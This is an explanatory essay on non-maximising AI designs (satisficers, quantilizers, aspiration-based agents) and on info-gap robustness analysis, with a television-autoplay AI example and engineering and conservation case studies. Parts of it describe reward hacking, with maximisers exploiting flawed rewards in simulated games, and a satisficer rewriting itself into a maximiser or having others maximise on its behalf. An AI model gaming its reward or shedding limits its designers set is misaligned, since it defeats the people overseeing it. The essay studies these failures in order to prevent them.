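Satisficing may not make AI safer by itself, even though a system that only has to reach a target need not go to extremes to exceed it. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Mindermann on the Occam's razor result, explained why in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He considers a machine that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a target. If it gains one unit of utility per paperclip and its target is nine, it can stop once there is a 90% probability that it has made ten.

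A satisficer that can rewrite its own program can turn itself into a maximiser with the same utility function. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so its expected utility is at least as high as the satisficer's. If the satisficer has a plan that meets its target, becoming a maximiser therefore meets the target too, and may be easier if the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple.

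The argument shows that a satisficer has no reason *not* to become a maximiser, which is weaker than the post's title suggests. A reader of the post described a case where a satisficer does have a reason to become one. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine and then, if she declines, ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she becomes a maximiser, she will hold out for ten, which raises her expectation to nine, her target. Another reader replied that a satisficer who chose whole strategies would not need to rewrite herself, but in this case she would already be acting like a maximiser.

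A target for *expected* utility also permits gambles that will almost certainly fail. A 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected yield of ten, which is enough for Armstrong's satisficer. Similarly, a requirement that evenings be good enough on average could allow a few terrible ones.

A robust satisficer is less indifferent, because it can choose between acceptable policies by how robust they are. At a requirement of 0.2, a maximiser that trusted the estimate b = 0 would choose autoplay, which is less robust than asking, so the robust satisficer has a reason not to hand it the television. At 0.6 it no longer has that reason, because both would choose autoplay.

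### Quantilizers

Another way to restrain an AI is to keep it close to what people already do. Jessica Taylor proposed this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in work summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random from the best fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q shrinks it comes closer to always taking the action in the distribution with the highest estimated value.

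Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest until the probabilities again add up to 1. What it keeps had a total probability of q, so it multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q. If an action straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps only part of that action's probability. Therefore, for every action,

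Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, where c can be any function that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm under the trusted distribution. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the expected harm under that distribution. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, which makes it attractive for an AI whose model of humans is wrong.

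Suppose a considerate housemate lets the next episode run automatically on 5% of evenings, asks on 45% and does nothing on 50%. The AI ranks autoplay first and asking second, so the top tenth of the housemate's choices is half autoplay and half asking. If b = 0, the quantilizer's policy is worth 1.03 an evening and the housemate's is worth 0.37. If b = 2, autoplay does harm of 0.614 and asking does none. The housemate's expected harm is then 0.05 × 0.614 ≈ 0.031, and the quantilizer's is ten times as much, 0.5 × 0.614 ≈ 0.307. When benefits are included, the housemate leaves the viewer 0.09 better off on average, while the quantilizer leaves them 0.17 worse off.

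The bound holds however large b is, but it is useful only if ten times the harm in the trusted distribution is still tolerable. For that, the housemate's occasional mistakes would have to be rarer or milder. Quantilizing also cannot remove a bias that already shapes most of what people do. If the AI trusted the viewer's own choices instead, it would do worse still, because the viewer picks another episode on 80% of evenings and the top tenth would contain only episodes.

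Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states the condition more precisely. Carey divides the true value of an action into the reward the AI was given and a remainder which that reward omits, and assumes that the remainder lowers the true value of the demonstrated actions by at most k on average. If the remainder is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected stated reward minus k/q. If the remainder can be arbitrarily good or bad, large benefits from some demonstrated actions can cancel out large harms from others in the average, and only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

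Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed rewards. The maximisers exploited the flaws. One was rewarded for making a hopping robot lean forward and made it fall over, and another trapped a pinball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. In pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

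Quantilizers have some protection against Armstrong's problem. As MIRI explains, a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. By the inequality for Q(a), the probability that it does so is at most 1/q times the probability under that distribution.

Quantilizing offers weaker protection when choices are repeated. If a harm depends on one particular sequence of choices over seven evenings, quantilizing separately each evening with q = 0.1 can make that sequence up to ten million times as likely. Harms that simply add up across evenings stay within the factor of ten, provided that each evening's harm does not depend on earlier choices. The *Quantilization* page on the forum LessWrong describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build.

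### Agents that aim at a target

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise at all. In *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone can write down an objective that would be safe for a very capable AI to maximise. They propose giving the AI *aspirations* instead, which are goals stated as constraints.

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. The quantity can be observable, such as the number of apples in a house, and more of it need not be better. The target is an exact value because an agent told to get at least a certain number of apples could still get as many as possible.

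For example, an agent may walk to a market, take a bus that arrives in time two times out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. It can get 2.5 apples on average by walking there with probability 5/6 and buying one pack, and otherwise staying at home. It can get the same average by always taking the bus and, when the bus arrives in time, buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4.

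Meeting a target on average is not always acceptable. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate could choose at random between an ice age and runaway warming, with the odds set so that the expected temperature is right. The algorithm therefore looks for intermediate actions, but the guarantee covers only the average.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each. The user specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, and the algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall within that set if the goal is achievable and the agent's model of its surroundings is correct. The user can also require a minimum probability for an event, such as at least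 a six in seven chance that the television is off by midnight.

Many policies usually meet such a requirement, and Dima and colleagues use the choice among them to make the agent more cautious. The agent can favour actions close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid situations in which a fault could make its surroundings very unpredictable. They advise against maximising these safety measures too, and suggest using them only to make some actions more likely than others when the agent chooses at random. Their method does not answer Armstrong's objection, because Heitzig and colleagues leave aside the possibility that an agent might get others to maximise on its behalf.

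An aspiration-based agent in charge of the television would need to predict what the viewer does, but it would not need to infer what the viewer wants once somebody had set the aspiration. Its guarantee assumes that those predictions are correct. Its designers would need a measure of robustness to find out how wrong the predictions could be before the television stayed on too late too often.

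## How info-gap analysis measures robustness

Info-gap analysis is named for an information gap, which Ben-Haim's *Managing innovation dilemmas* describes as the difference between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly. For the television's AI, the missing fact is the size of the pull, b. The analysis leaves b unknown and measures each policy's robustness by working out how large b could be before the policy fell short of the requirement.

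### Three ingredients

Every info-gap analysis needs a model of the system, a requirement and an info-gap model of the uncertainty. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces all three with a beam supported at each end. The system model gives the bending at each point for any load. The requirement is that the bending never exceed what the beam can withstand. The info-gap model describes uncertainty about the load, which the engineer has estimated without knowing how far the real load may differ from the estimate. If the estimated load is even along the beam, the robustness is the heaviest even load the beam can bear minus the estimated load, which is the safety margin an engineer would probably have looked for anyway.

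In the television example, the system model consists of the values of the three policies. With β fixed at 1, these are ln 4 − b for autoplay, 0.677 − 0.2b for asking and 0 for doing nothing. The requirement is a number, V. The *info-gap model* is a family of sets of possible pulls, one for each horizon of uncertainty h:

U(h) = {b : |b| ≤ h}, for every h ≥ 0.

At h = 0.5, for example, the set contains every pull from −0.5 to 0.5. A negative b is a pull towards bed, such as guilt about staying up that does not reflect anything the viewer values.

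These sets have two properties. *Nesting* means that a set with a larger horizon contains every set with a smaller one, so h can serve as a measure of error. *Contraction* means that at h = 0 the set contains only the best estimate, here b = 0. The lecture notes attribute both properties to all info-gap models, but Ben-Haim's *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* describes contraction as common, not universal.

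An ordinary margin of error, such as "0 ± 0.5", fixes h in advance. In an info-gap model, both h and b are unknown, and the family of sets has no largest member, so it contains no worst case. Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, allows one exception, for quantities that are limited by definition, such as a probability, which cannot exceed 1. The model also assigns no probabilities, so it does not treat a pull of 0.1 as any more likely than a pull of 3.

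### The robustness function

The robustness function combines the three ingredients:

robustness of a policy at V = max { h : (min of the policy's value over all b in U(h)) ≥ V }.

A policy's robustness is the largest horizon of uncertainty at which its worst value, over all the pulls within that horizon, still meets the requirement.

The easiest way to calculate robustness is to find an option's worst case within the horizon h, and then the largest h at which that worst case still meets the requirement. The value of autoplay falls as b rises, so its worst case is b = h, where it is worth ln 4 − h. This meets the requirement as long as h is at most **ln 4 − V**. The worst case for asking is also b = h, where it is worth 0.677 − 0.2h. This meets the requirement as long as h is at most (0.677 − V)/0.2, which equals **2 + ln 4 − 5V**.

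| Requirement V | Robustness of autoplay | Robustness of asking | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 3.386 | Asking |
| 0.5 | 0.886 | 0.886 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.786 | 0.386 | Autoplay |

At these horizons, a viewer who values the episode and bed equally would watch on 80% of evenings with a pull of 1.386 and on 97% with a pull of 3.386. So if the only requirement is to do no harm (V = 0), asking remains acceptable even with a pull strong enough to make this viewer watch on nearly every evening.

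Ben-Haim is explicit that robustness doesn't measure how wrong the analyst actually is, and he leaves the analyst to judge whether a given robustness is large. For the television, somebody has to decide whether a pull above 0.886 is plausible, and they can't tell from the viewing record.

One can also fix a horizon and use the function to find the value that each policy guarantees within it. At h = 2, asking guarantees 0.277, while autoplay guarantees only that the harm will not exceed 0.614. Choosing the policy with the better guarantee at a fixed horizon is *maximin*, Wald's rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best.

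### The price of a demanding requirement

Both policies lose robustness as V rises. In general, raising V can't increase a policy's robustness, because a policy worth at least 0.6 for every pull within some horizon is also worth at least 0.5 for each of those pulls.

However, the policies lose robustness at different rates as the requirement V rises. Raising V from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces robustness by 0.1 under autoplay and by 0.5 under asking. *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2016) treats the slope of a robustness curve as the *cost of robustness*, the performance one must give up to tolerate a given amount of extra error. To tolerate one more unit of pull, the viewer must lower V by 1 under autoplay but by only 0.2 under asking.

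A design has no robustness if the viewer demands all the value that the model predicts for it. The predicted value of autoplay is 1.386, and at V = 1.386 its robustness is ln 4 − 1.386 = 0. The robustness of asking reaches zero at its own predicted value, V = 0.677. Ben-Haim calls this *zeroing* and concludes that predicted outcomes are a poor basis for choosing between designs when the models may be badly wrong. In the television example, the slightest pull towards the episode makes both predictions too high.

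Autoplay may still be the right choice despite zeroing. For a viewer who requires a value of 1, autoplay has a robustness of 0.386, while asking would miss that requirement even if the AI's estimates were exactly right. Autoplay's predicted value is fragile, but for this viewer autoplay is the most robust policy as well as the one with the best prediction.

### When robustness curves cross

Asking is more robust than autoplay when V is below 0.5 and less robust when V is above it, so their lines cross at V = 0.5 on a graph of robustness against V. Ben-Haim proved a condition for such crossings in a class of simple models where the best and worst outcomes move away from the estimate in proportion to h. The curves of two options cross at a positive robustness exactly when the option with the better predicted outcome is also more sensitive to error. Autoplay meets this condition because its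 predicted value is about twice that of asking and its value changes five times as fast with b.

For a viewer who watches on only 60% of evenings, the curves would not cross. The estimate of Δ is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, so the predicted value is 0.405 for autoplay and 0.481 for asking. Asking has the higher predicted value and is less sensitive to error, so autoplay is not more robust at any requirement.

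Suppose this viewer shares the television with the original one, and each requires at least 0.2. According to Ben-Haim's lecture notes, one way to combine several requirements is to take the robustness of the most vulnerable one. Autoplay has a robustness of 1.186 for the keener viewer but only 0.205 for the other, so its overall robustness is 0.205. Asking has a robustness of 2.386 for the keener viewer and 1.405 for the other, so its overall robustness is 1.405. The AI should therefore ask the household, even though its estimates favour autoplay for one of the viewers.

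The crossing at V = 0.5 does not depend on the exact form of the info-gap model. Autoplay and asking are both worth 0.5 when Δ = 0.5. For any requirement below 0.5, asking is acceptable at every Δ where autoplay is, and at some lower values of Δ. Suppose the sets also allowed for errors in β, so that at horizon h the true β could be any positive number within h of 1. At V = 0, the robustness of autoplay would drop from 1.386 to 0.779 and that of asking from 3.386 to 2.407, but the curves would still cross at V = 0.5.

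This is a lucky feature of the example, in which a single unknown, Δ, determines how good both policies are. If one policy depended mainly on the viewer's pull and another mainly on how much sleep the viewer needs, the ranking could change with how the analyst scaled one error against the other, because an error of 1 in the pull is not obviously the same size as an error of one hour in the sleep.

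Some analysts avoid the problem of units by measuring errors as percentages of the estimates. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, does this for an animal that must either keep feeding where it is or move to another patch. Suppose a squirrel expects 10 units of food if it stays. If it moves, it expects 16 but uses up a known 4 on the journey, which leaves 12. If the squirrel needs 5 units to survive, staying is acceptable until the food falls 50% short of the estimated 10, and moving is acceptable until the food falls about 44% short of the estimated 16. If it needs 9, these limits are 10% for staying and about 19% for moving. So the squirrel should stay if it needs little food and move if it needs more.

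Error in b, the television's pull, can't be measured as a percentage of the best estimate, because an AI that assumes people have no bias estimates b as 0, and any percentage of 0 is 0. Every set would contain only b = 0, and any policy that met the requirement under the best estimates would appear to have unlimited robustness.

### The robustness of doing nothing

When V is 0 or less, doing nothing is acceptable at every horizon, so its robustness is unlimited. When V is above 0, doing nothing misses the requirement even at h = 0, so no horizon satisfies the condition in the robustness function, and the robustness is zero by Ben-Haim's convention.

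Under that convention, a policy can have zero robustness in two different situations. Autoplay has zero robustness at V = 1.386, but it meets the requirement if the estimates are right and exceeds it if the viewer feels a pull towards bed. Doing nothing has zero robustness at V = 0.1 because it is certain to fail. An analyst who sees a zero should therefore check whether the policy meets the requirement when the estimates are right.

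Doing nothing is also an exception to zeroing. At V = 0, its predicted value equals the requirement, yet its robustness is unlimited. Ben-Haim notes that zeroing holds only if a larger error can always make the outcome worse. In this example, no error in b can change the value of a television that does nothing.

With all three policies available, the most robust choice depends on V as follows:

| Requirement | Most robust policy |
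|---|---|
| V ≤ 0 | Do nothing |
| 0 < V < 0.5 | Ask each evening |
| 0.5 < V < 1.386 | Autoplay |
| V > 1.386 | None is acceptable, even on the estimates |

The most robust policy changes abruptly at V = 0. An AI required only to avoid harm will do nothing. If the viewer raises the requirement to 0.01, the robustness of doing nothing drops from unlimited to zero, and asking becomes the most robust policy, with a robustness of 3.336. A designer who wants a useful machine must therefore demand some benefit, however small, and accept a guarantee that holds only up to a certain pull.

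### The innovation dilemma

Ben-Haim uses the term *innovation dilemma* for the choice between a familiar option and one that looks much better but is much less well understood. A health service may face it with a new vaccination programme, or a farmer with a new seed. The decision-maker has needs that must be met, and the familiar option may not meet them.

There is a strong reason to try the innovation if the present situation is clearly unacceptable, and little reason to take the risk if it is perfectly satisfactory. Ben-Haim concludes that no general rule such as "always try to improve" can be right, because the choice depends on what the decision-maker needs. Crossing robustness curves show this dependence quantitatively, since the innovation is more robust when requirements are demanding and the familiar option is more robust when they are modest.

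Ben-Haim gives the example of an engineer who has drilled a hole in a metal plate and must decide whether to polish it. Stress builds up around the edge of a hole, and the engineer wants to limit the ratio of that stress to the stress in the rest of the plate. The unpolished hole should be almost perfectly round, which gives a predicted ratio of 2.0, but drilling may have left small blemishes that concentrate the stress. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly out of round, which raises the predicted ratio to 2.9. The robustness curves cross at 3.3. Leaving the hole unpolished is more robust if the plate can only withstand a ratio below that, and polishing is more robust if the plate can withstand a higher one.

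The dilemma arises when the option with the better predicted outcome is also the more uncertain one. Novelty is a common reason for that uncertainty, but not a necessary one, since leaving a hole unpolished is not an innovation. *Policy dilemma of innovation* (Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt, 2013) applies the same method to an insect pest, the light brown apple moth in California.

In the television example, autoplay is the promising but uncertain option. Doing nothing resembles a limiting case Ben-Haim describes, in which the value of making no change is completely known. In that case, the decision-maker knows for certain whether making no change will meet the requirement.

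A policy can appear robust just because the analyst left out the errors that would affect it most. Asking looks like the well-understood option only because the example treats its fixed benefit of 0.4 as known. Suppose the nightly question irritates the viewer so much that the true figure is −0.1. Asking would then be worth −0.1 + 0.2Δ, and its robustness at V = 0 would be 0.886 instead of 3.386, below autoplay's 1.386. The AI's robustness calculation would not reveal this, because its info-gap model allows only for errors in b.

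### Opportuneness

Errors can also turn out well. If b is negative, the viewer likes the episode more than the AI thinks, and autoplay is worth more than predicted. Info-gap analysis measures this possibility with *opportuneness*, the smallest horizon at which an outcome much better than required becomes possible. If W is the value that would count as a windfall,

opportuneness of a policy at W = min { h : (max of the policy's value over all b in U(h)) ≥ W }.

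Lower opportuneness is better, because a smaller error is then enough for a windfall. The best case within a horizon h is b = −h, where autoplay is worth ln 4 + h. For a windfall of W = 2, the opportuneness of autoplay is 2 − ln 4 ≈ 0.614. Asking is worth 0.677 + 0.2h in its best case, so the viewer would need a pull towards bed of about 6.614 to reach the same windfall. Doing nothing can never produce a windfall, so Ben-Haim assigns it infinite opportuneness.

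Robustness requires every pull within the horizon to give an acceptable outcome, but opportuneness requires only one to give a windfall, so an opportuneness of 0.614 does not guarantee any outcome. Opportuneness also depends on a part of the info-gap model that does not affect robustness. If the designer were sure that nothing pulls the viewer towards bed, the sets would contain no negative values of b. Each policy's robustness would stay the same, but a value of 2 would be impossible.

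Ben-Haim calls robustness and opportuneness *sympathetic* when a change of policy improves both, and *antagonistic* when it improves one but worsens the other. Suppose the AI can also alternate, using autoplay one evening and asking the next, and the requirement applies to the average.

| Policy | Robustness at V = 0 | Robustness at V = 0.6 | Opportuneness at W = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every evening | 3.386 | 0.386 | 6.614 |
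| Alternate | 1.720 | 0.720 | 1.614 |
| Autoplay every evening | 1.386 | 0.786 | 0.614 |

More autoplay always makes a windfall easier to reach. For a viewer with modest needs (V = 0), it also reduces robustness, so the viewer has to choose between safety and the chance of a windfall. A viewer with high demands (V = 0.6) doesn't face this trade-off, because more autoplay also improves robustness.

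Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between options of similar robustness, and *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* suggests the same in an engineering example. At V = 0.5, where autoplay and asking are equally robust, this would favour autoplay. That is risky if the purpose is to prevent harm, because both policies miss the requirement once b exceeds 0.886, but autoplay's value then falls five times as fast. Neither robustness nor opportuneness measures how bad a failure would be. The designer can find that out by also checking a lower requirement. At V = 0, asking tolerates a pull 2 units larger than autoplay does.

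## What info-gap analysis has done in engineering and conservation

Nobody has measured how strongly televisions attract people, so it is hard to judge whether a policy's robustness is large. Engineers, who were the first to use info-gap analysis, usually know roughly how much materials and loads vary, so they can compare a tolerable error with a likely one. They also find out they were wrong when a part breaks.

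### From mechanical reliability to general decisions

Ben-Haim first applied info-gap analysis to mechanical reliability. An engineer may have to design a building for an earthquake unlike any on record, or predict how a cracked beam will vibrate without knowing where the crack is. Such cases are too rare and varied for engineers to estimate probabilities reliably.

The same difficulty arises outside engineering. *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, a page from Technion, the university where Ben-Haim works, describes the general theory of decisions as the fourth stage in the method's development. The theory grew out of the work on mechanical reliability, and Ben-Haim set it out in books published in 2001 and 2006. Researchers have since applied it to project management, medicine, finance, homeland security and conservation. The formula for robustness is the same in all these fields, but researchers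 may lack the evidence that tells an engineer whether a given robustness is large.

### A latch that must not break

A small plastic latch holds shut the compartment door of an electronic device and bends whenever someone opens or closes the door. It is made of a polycarbonate that starts to fail at a stress of 55 megapascals (MPa). A computer simulation predicts a peak stress of about 28 MPa if the latch bends by the expected 0.50 mm, so the latch appears to be nearly twice as strong as it needs to be.

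That prediction depends on six uncertain quantities: four properties of the plastic, the distance the latch bends, and a factor for the extra stress when it springs back. The info-gap model gives each quantity a range that widens with the horizon h. Three of them show how the ranges work:

| Quantity | Best estimate | Range at h = 0.4 | Range at h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance bent (mm) | 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
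| Elastic modulus (GPa) | 2.0 | 2.0 to 2.4 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Shear modulus (GPa) | 0.73 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.71 to 1.11 |

The elastic and shear moduli measure how stiffly the plastic resists stretching and twisting. The range for the elastic modulus extends only upwards from the engineers' estimate because they are confident the true figure is not lower. At h = 1, the ranges for the plastic are typical of manufacturers' published data. The range for bending is a rougher guess about extreme use.

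To find the robustness, the engineers search the ranges at each horizon for the combination of values that produces the most stress. Each simulation takes four minutes on a laptop, and the whole curve needs several hundred simulations. With about 5 MPa allowed for numerical error, the robustness is 0.40 if the stress may reach 55 MPa and 0.10 if it must stay below 45 MPa. The latch that looked twice as strong as necessary could therefore fail under values well inside the typical ranges.

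A latch 20% longer and wider has less than half the predicted peak stress of the original. Its robustness at the stricter 45 MPa limit is about 1, so it would stay within that limit for every combination in the typical ranges. But it needs 44% more plastic, so the manufacturer has to decide whether the extra robustness is worth the cost.

The comparison is informative because h = 1 corresponds to something manufacturers have measured. There is no comparable table of typical pulls for the television.

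The latch analysis is also incomplete. It leaves out drops, so a latch could tolerate large errors in all six quantities and still snap when someone drops the device. But a manufacturer can discover this cheaply by dropping some prototypes.

### Three ways to save a rhino

Conservation planners can rarely test a plan on a prototype. In the mid-1980s the Sumatran rhinoceros survived only in a few small, scattered populations. In 1987 Maguire and colleagues compared several ways of saving it and found that captive breeding had the highest expected utility. Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues re-examined a simplified version of that decision with info-gap analysis in *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management* (2005).

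One conservation study compared three options for protecting rhinos: moving them elsewhere (translocation), creating a new reserve, and breeding them in captivity. The utility of an option is the probability that the population will survive for 30 years, which depends on what threatens the population.

| Threat | Probability of threat | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
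| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Expected utility | | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.195 |

Demographic accidents are chance events, such as a run of male calves, that can wipe out a small population. Captive breeding has the highest expected utility because it works so well against poaching and disease, but it is almost useless against demographic accidents, the most likely threat.

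Regan and colleagues allowed every number in the table to be wrong by up to the same fraction, α, which corresponds to h. At a requirement of 0.12, they recommend captive breeding but warn that its robustness is low. At 0.07, they recommend the new reserve, which has a robustness of about 0.34. At 0.2 or more, none of the options is acceptable. These are low standards, since a requirement of 0.07 allows a 93% chance that the population will die out within 30 years.

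### Recalculating the curves

The recommendations depend on where the robustness curves cross. Regan and colleagues report that the reserve overtakes captive breeding at an α of about 0.15, and that captive breeding becomes the worst of the three options beyond 0.4. Their table and equations give different figures.

In the worst case at a given α, every survival probability falls to (1 − α) times its estimate. The probabilities of the threats also shift towards demographic accidents, where all three options do worst. Demographic accidents start with a probability of 0.5, and the other three threats together also have 0.5. The first can therefore rise by the fraction α while the others fall by the same fraction, and the total is still 1. For captive breeding, demographic accidents contribute 0.005 to the expected utility and the other threats contribute 0.19, so the worst case is

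(1 − α) × [0.005(1 + α) + 0.19(1 − α)] = (1 − α)(0.195 − 0.185α).

The same steps give (1 − α)(0.14 − 0.05α) for the reserve and (1 − α)(0.095 − 0.045α) for translocation. Captive breeding and the reserve are equal when 0.195 − 0.185α = 0.14 − 0.05α, which gives α = 0.055/0.135 ≈ 0.407.

| | Regan and colleagues | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| α where the reserve overtakes captive breeding | about 0.15 | 0.407 |
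| α where captive breeding becomes the worst option | about 0.4 | 0.714 |
| Robustness of the reserve at 0.07 | about 0.34 | 0.413 |
| Robustness of captive breeding at 0.07 | not stated | 0.411 |

The advice for a requirement of 0.12 still holds, since captive breeding has a robustness of 0.221 there and the reserve only 0.108. At 0.07 the reserve is still ahead, but the two options are effectively tied. Raising the requirement to 0.071, or raising captive breeding's chance of success against poaching from 0.90 to 0.92, would put captive breeding ahead. Regan and colleagues say they assigned all the utilities subjectively, for illustration.

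The difference also affects their broader conclusion that the reserve is preferable over most of the range of uncertainty. On the recalculated curves, captive breeding is more robust at every requirement from 0.071 up to its expected utility of 0.195. The reserve is more robust only if the planner would accept less than about a 7% chance of survival. Nothing in the published inputs explains the discrepancy.

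### What happened to the rhinos

Conservationists tried breeding rhinos in captivity. According to Regan and colleagues, this failed to increase the number of rhinos, and capturing wild animals substantially harmed at least some of the populations.

The info-gap analysis came 18 years after the original decision, and at a requirement of 0.12 it would also have led to captive breeding, so this case doesn't show that the method succeeded. The numbers may not have been wrong, either. Regan and colleagues list other possible explanations for the failure, including that the planners had overlooked a threat, that the threats changed over time, or that the numbers were right and the rhinos were unlucky.

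Regan and colleagues' info-gap model covers only errors in the probabilities and utilities. In the model, each population faces exactly one of the four threats, although Regan and colleagues think the rhinos most likely faced all four at once. No value of α allows for that. An AI makes the same kind of error if its model of humans has no term for bias.

### Weeds, owls and plantations

The rhino study was an early example of a use of the method that became common. The method can work with a quantity that managers can check, as searches for invasive species show. McCarthy (2014), in *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions*, describes a manager deciding how long to search a site for an invasive plant. The initial estimate is a 10% chance that the plant is there. A longer search costs more but lowers the chance that the plant is there and undetected.

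Suppose that a day's search finds the plant 80% of the time if it is present, and that the manager will accept at most a 5% chance of having missed it. If the initial estimate of a 10% chance that the plant is present is right, a search that finds nothing reduces that chance to 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. The search remains acceptable until the initial chance reaches about 21%, so the true initial chance could be twice the estimate. The manager can find out whether an error of that size is likely by searching similar sites thoroughly and counting how many have the plant. McCarthy points out that this takes time that could be spent searching the site itself.

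Technion's list of applications and abstracts, *Ecological and Environmental Economics*, includes several cases where the uncertainty model or the requirement changed the advice. Chisholm and Wintle (2012) compared conserving native vegetation with planting pines under unknown future carbon and water prices. When they assumed equal percentage errors in the two prices, conservation was more robust for investors who required a high return, and the plantation was more robust for those who would accept less. When they let the carbon price be much more uncertain than the water price, conservation became the more robust investment. They say analysts should use everything they know about the uncertainties, or at least justify treating them as equal.

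Whether more uncertainty favours caution can depend on the aim. Yokomizo and colleagues (2012) studied whether to import commercially useful plants that might escape and become weeds. Greater uncertainty made importing a plant less likely to be recommended when the aim was to avoid losses, but more likely when the aim was to make the largest net gain.

In other cases, the analysis left the choice unchanged. Arnold and colleagues (2014) studied how to share water between people and plants along the Kuiseb River in Namibia, where floods are erratic. Uncertainty about the floods made the strategies perform worse but hardly changed their ranking for either purpose. For burrowing owls in western Nebraska, the size of the budget mattered more. Post van der Burg and colleagues (2014) combined field data with predictive models and found that managers with enough money to treat every site should aim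 for the most owls. With less than about half that budget, they did better by choosing the sites and actions that gave the most owls for the money.

Schapaugh and Tyre (2013) applied the method to buying land for nature reserves, where each purchase affects what a planner can do next. They modeled the problem as a *Markov decision process*, a framework also used in reinforcement learning, in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. They then calculated how wrong those probabilities could be before a whole policy, not just a single purchase, fell below the required value. An AI that manages a viewer's evenings over a year would need this kind of analysis, because tonight's episode affects how tired the viewer is tomorrow.

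### Info-gap analysis and Robust Decision Making

The closest alternative to info-gap analysis in planning is RAND's Robust Decision Making. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its purpose as improving decisions rather than predictions, which is also the aim of info-gap analysis. Robust Decision Making starts with a large collection of simulated futures and looks for those in which a strategy does badly, whereas info-gap analysis works outwards from a best estimate.

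Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied info-gap analysis and robust decision making to the same decision about greenhouse gas emissions. In this problem, the climate might change abruptly beyond an unknown threshold, and governments could learn about the threshold over time. Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. The methods also treat gains and losses differently and use imprecise information about probabilities in different ways.

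Some details of the draft appear in a hostile review in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) by Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher who has long campaigned against info-gap analysis. According to the review, the draft compared four strategies under 2,662 combinations of assumptions. It used a version of DICE, a model of the economy and the climate, in which too much carbon dioxide could shut down a major system of Atlantic currents.

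Sniedovich objects that with so few combinations, Hall and colleagues could have checked every strategy in every one of them instead of working outwards from an estimate. Sniedovich also complains that the draft leaves out the formula for performance, so readers can't check the results. Both complaints about this comparison are reasonable, whether or not Sniedovich's wider case against searching around an estimate is right.

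Another dispute is over whether info-gap analysis is meant to rank options. The draft states that neither method ranks the options strictly, and that both summarise trade-offs to help people judge. Sniedovich replies that info-gap studies normally do rank options by robustness. The rhino study supports this, because it defines the best action as the most robust one for a given requirement. Still, the near tie at 0.07 shows why the draft's more modest description is wiser. From the ranking alone, a planner would learn that the reserve came first, but not that the options were almost equally robust, which the two curves show.

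The agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring, especially as the team had expertise in both. Lempert helped to develop Robust Decision Making, and Hall had published with Ben-Haim. But both analyses relied on the same climate model, so any error in that model that neither analysis allowed for would have affected both results.

### Has anyone checked the results?

All these studies evaluate options using model predictions. None reports what happened after someone followed its recommendation, or compares managers who used info-gap analysis with managers who did not. The rhino study does describe a real outcome, but of a decision made by maximising expected utility.

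McCarthy's review found the same gap across quantitative methods for conservation under uncertainty. McCarthy argues that such methods must help if their models are close enough to reality, but as of 2014 nobody had examined whether the models were that close. A fair test would be slow. In the rhino study, for example, the measure of success takes 30 years to observe, and even then the population's extinction would not prove that its estimated chance of survival was wrong.

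Engineers can test individual predictions much sooner by bending latches until they break. These tests check the stress model and the range of loads, but they do not show that choosing by robustness leads to better products than choosing by another rule with the same safety margin.

### What these applications have in common

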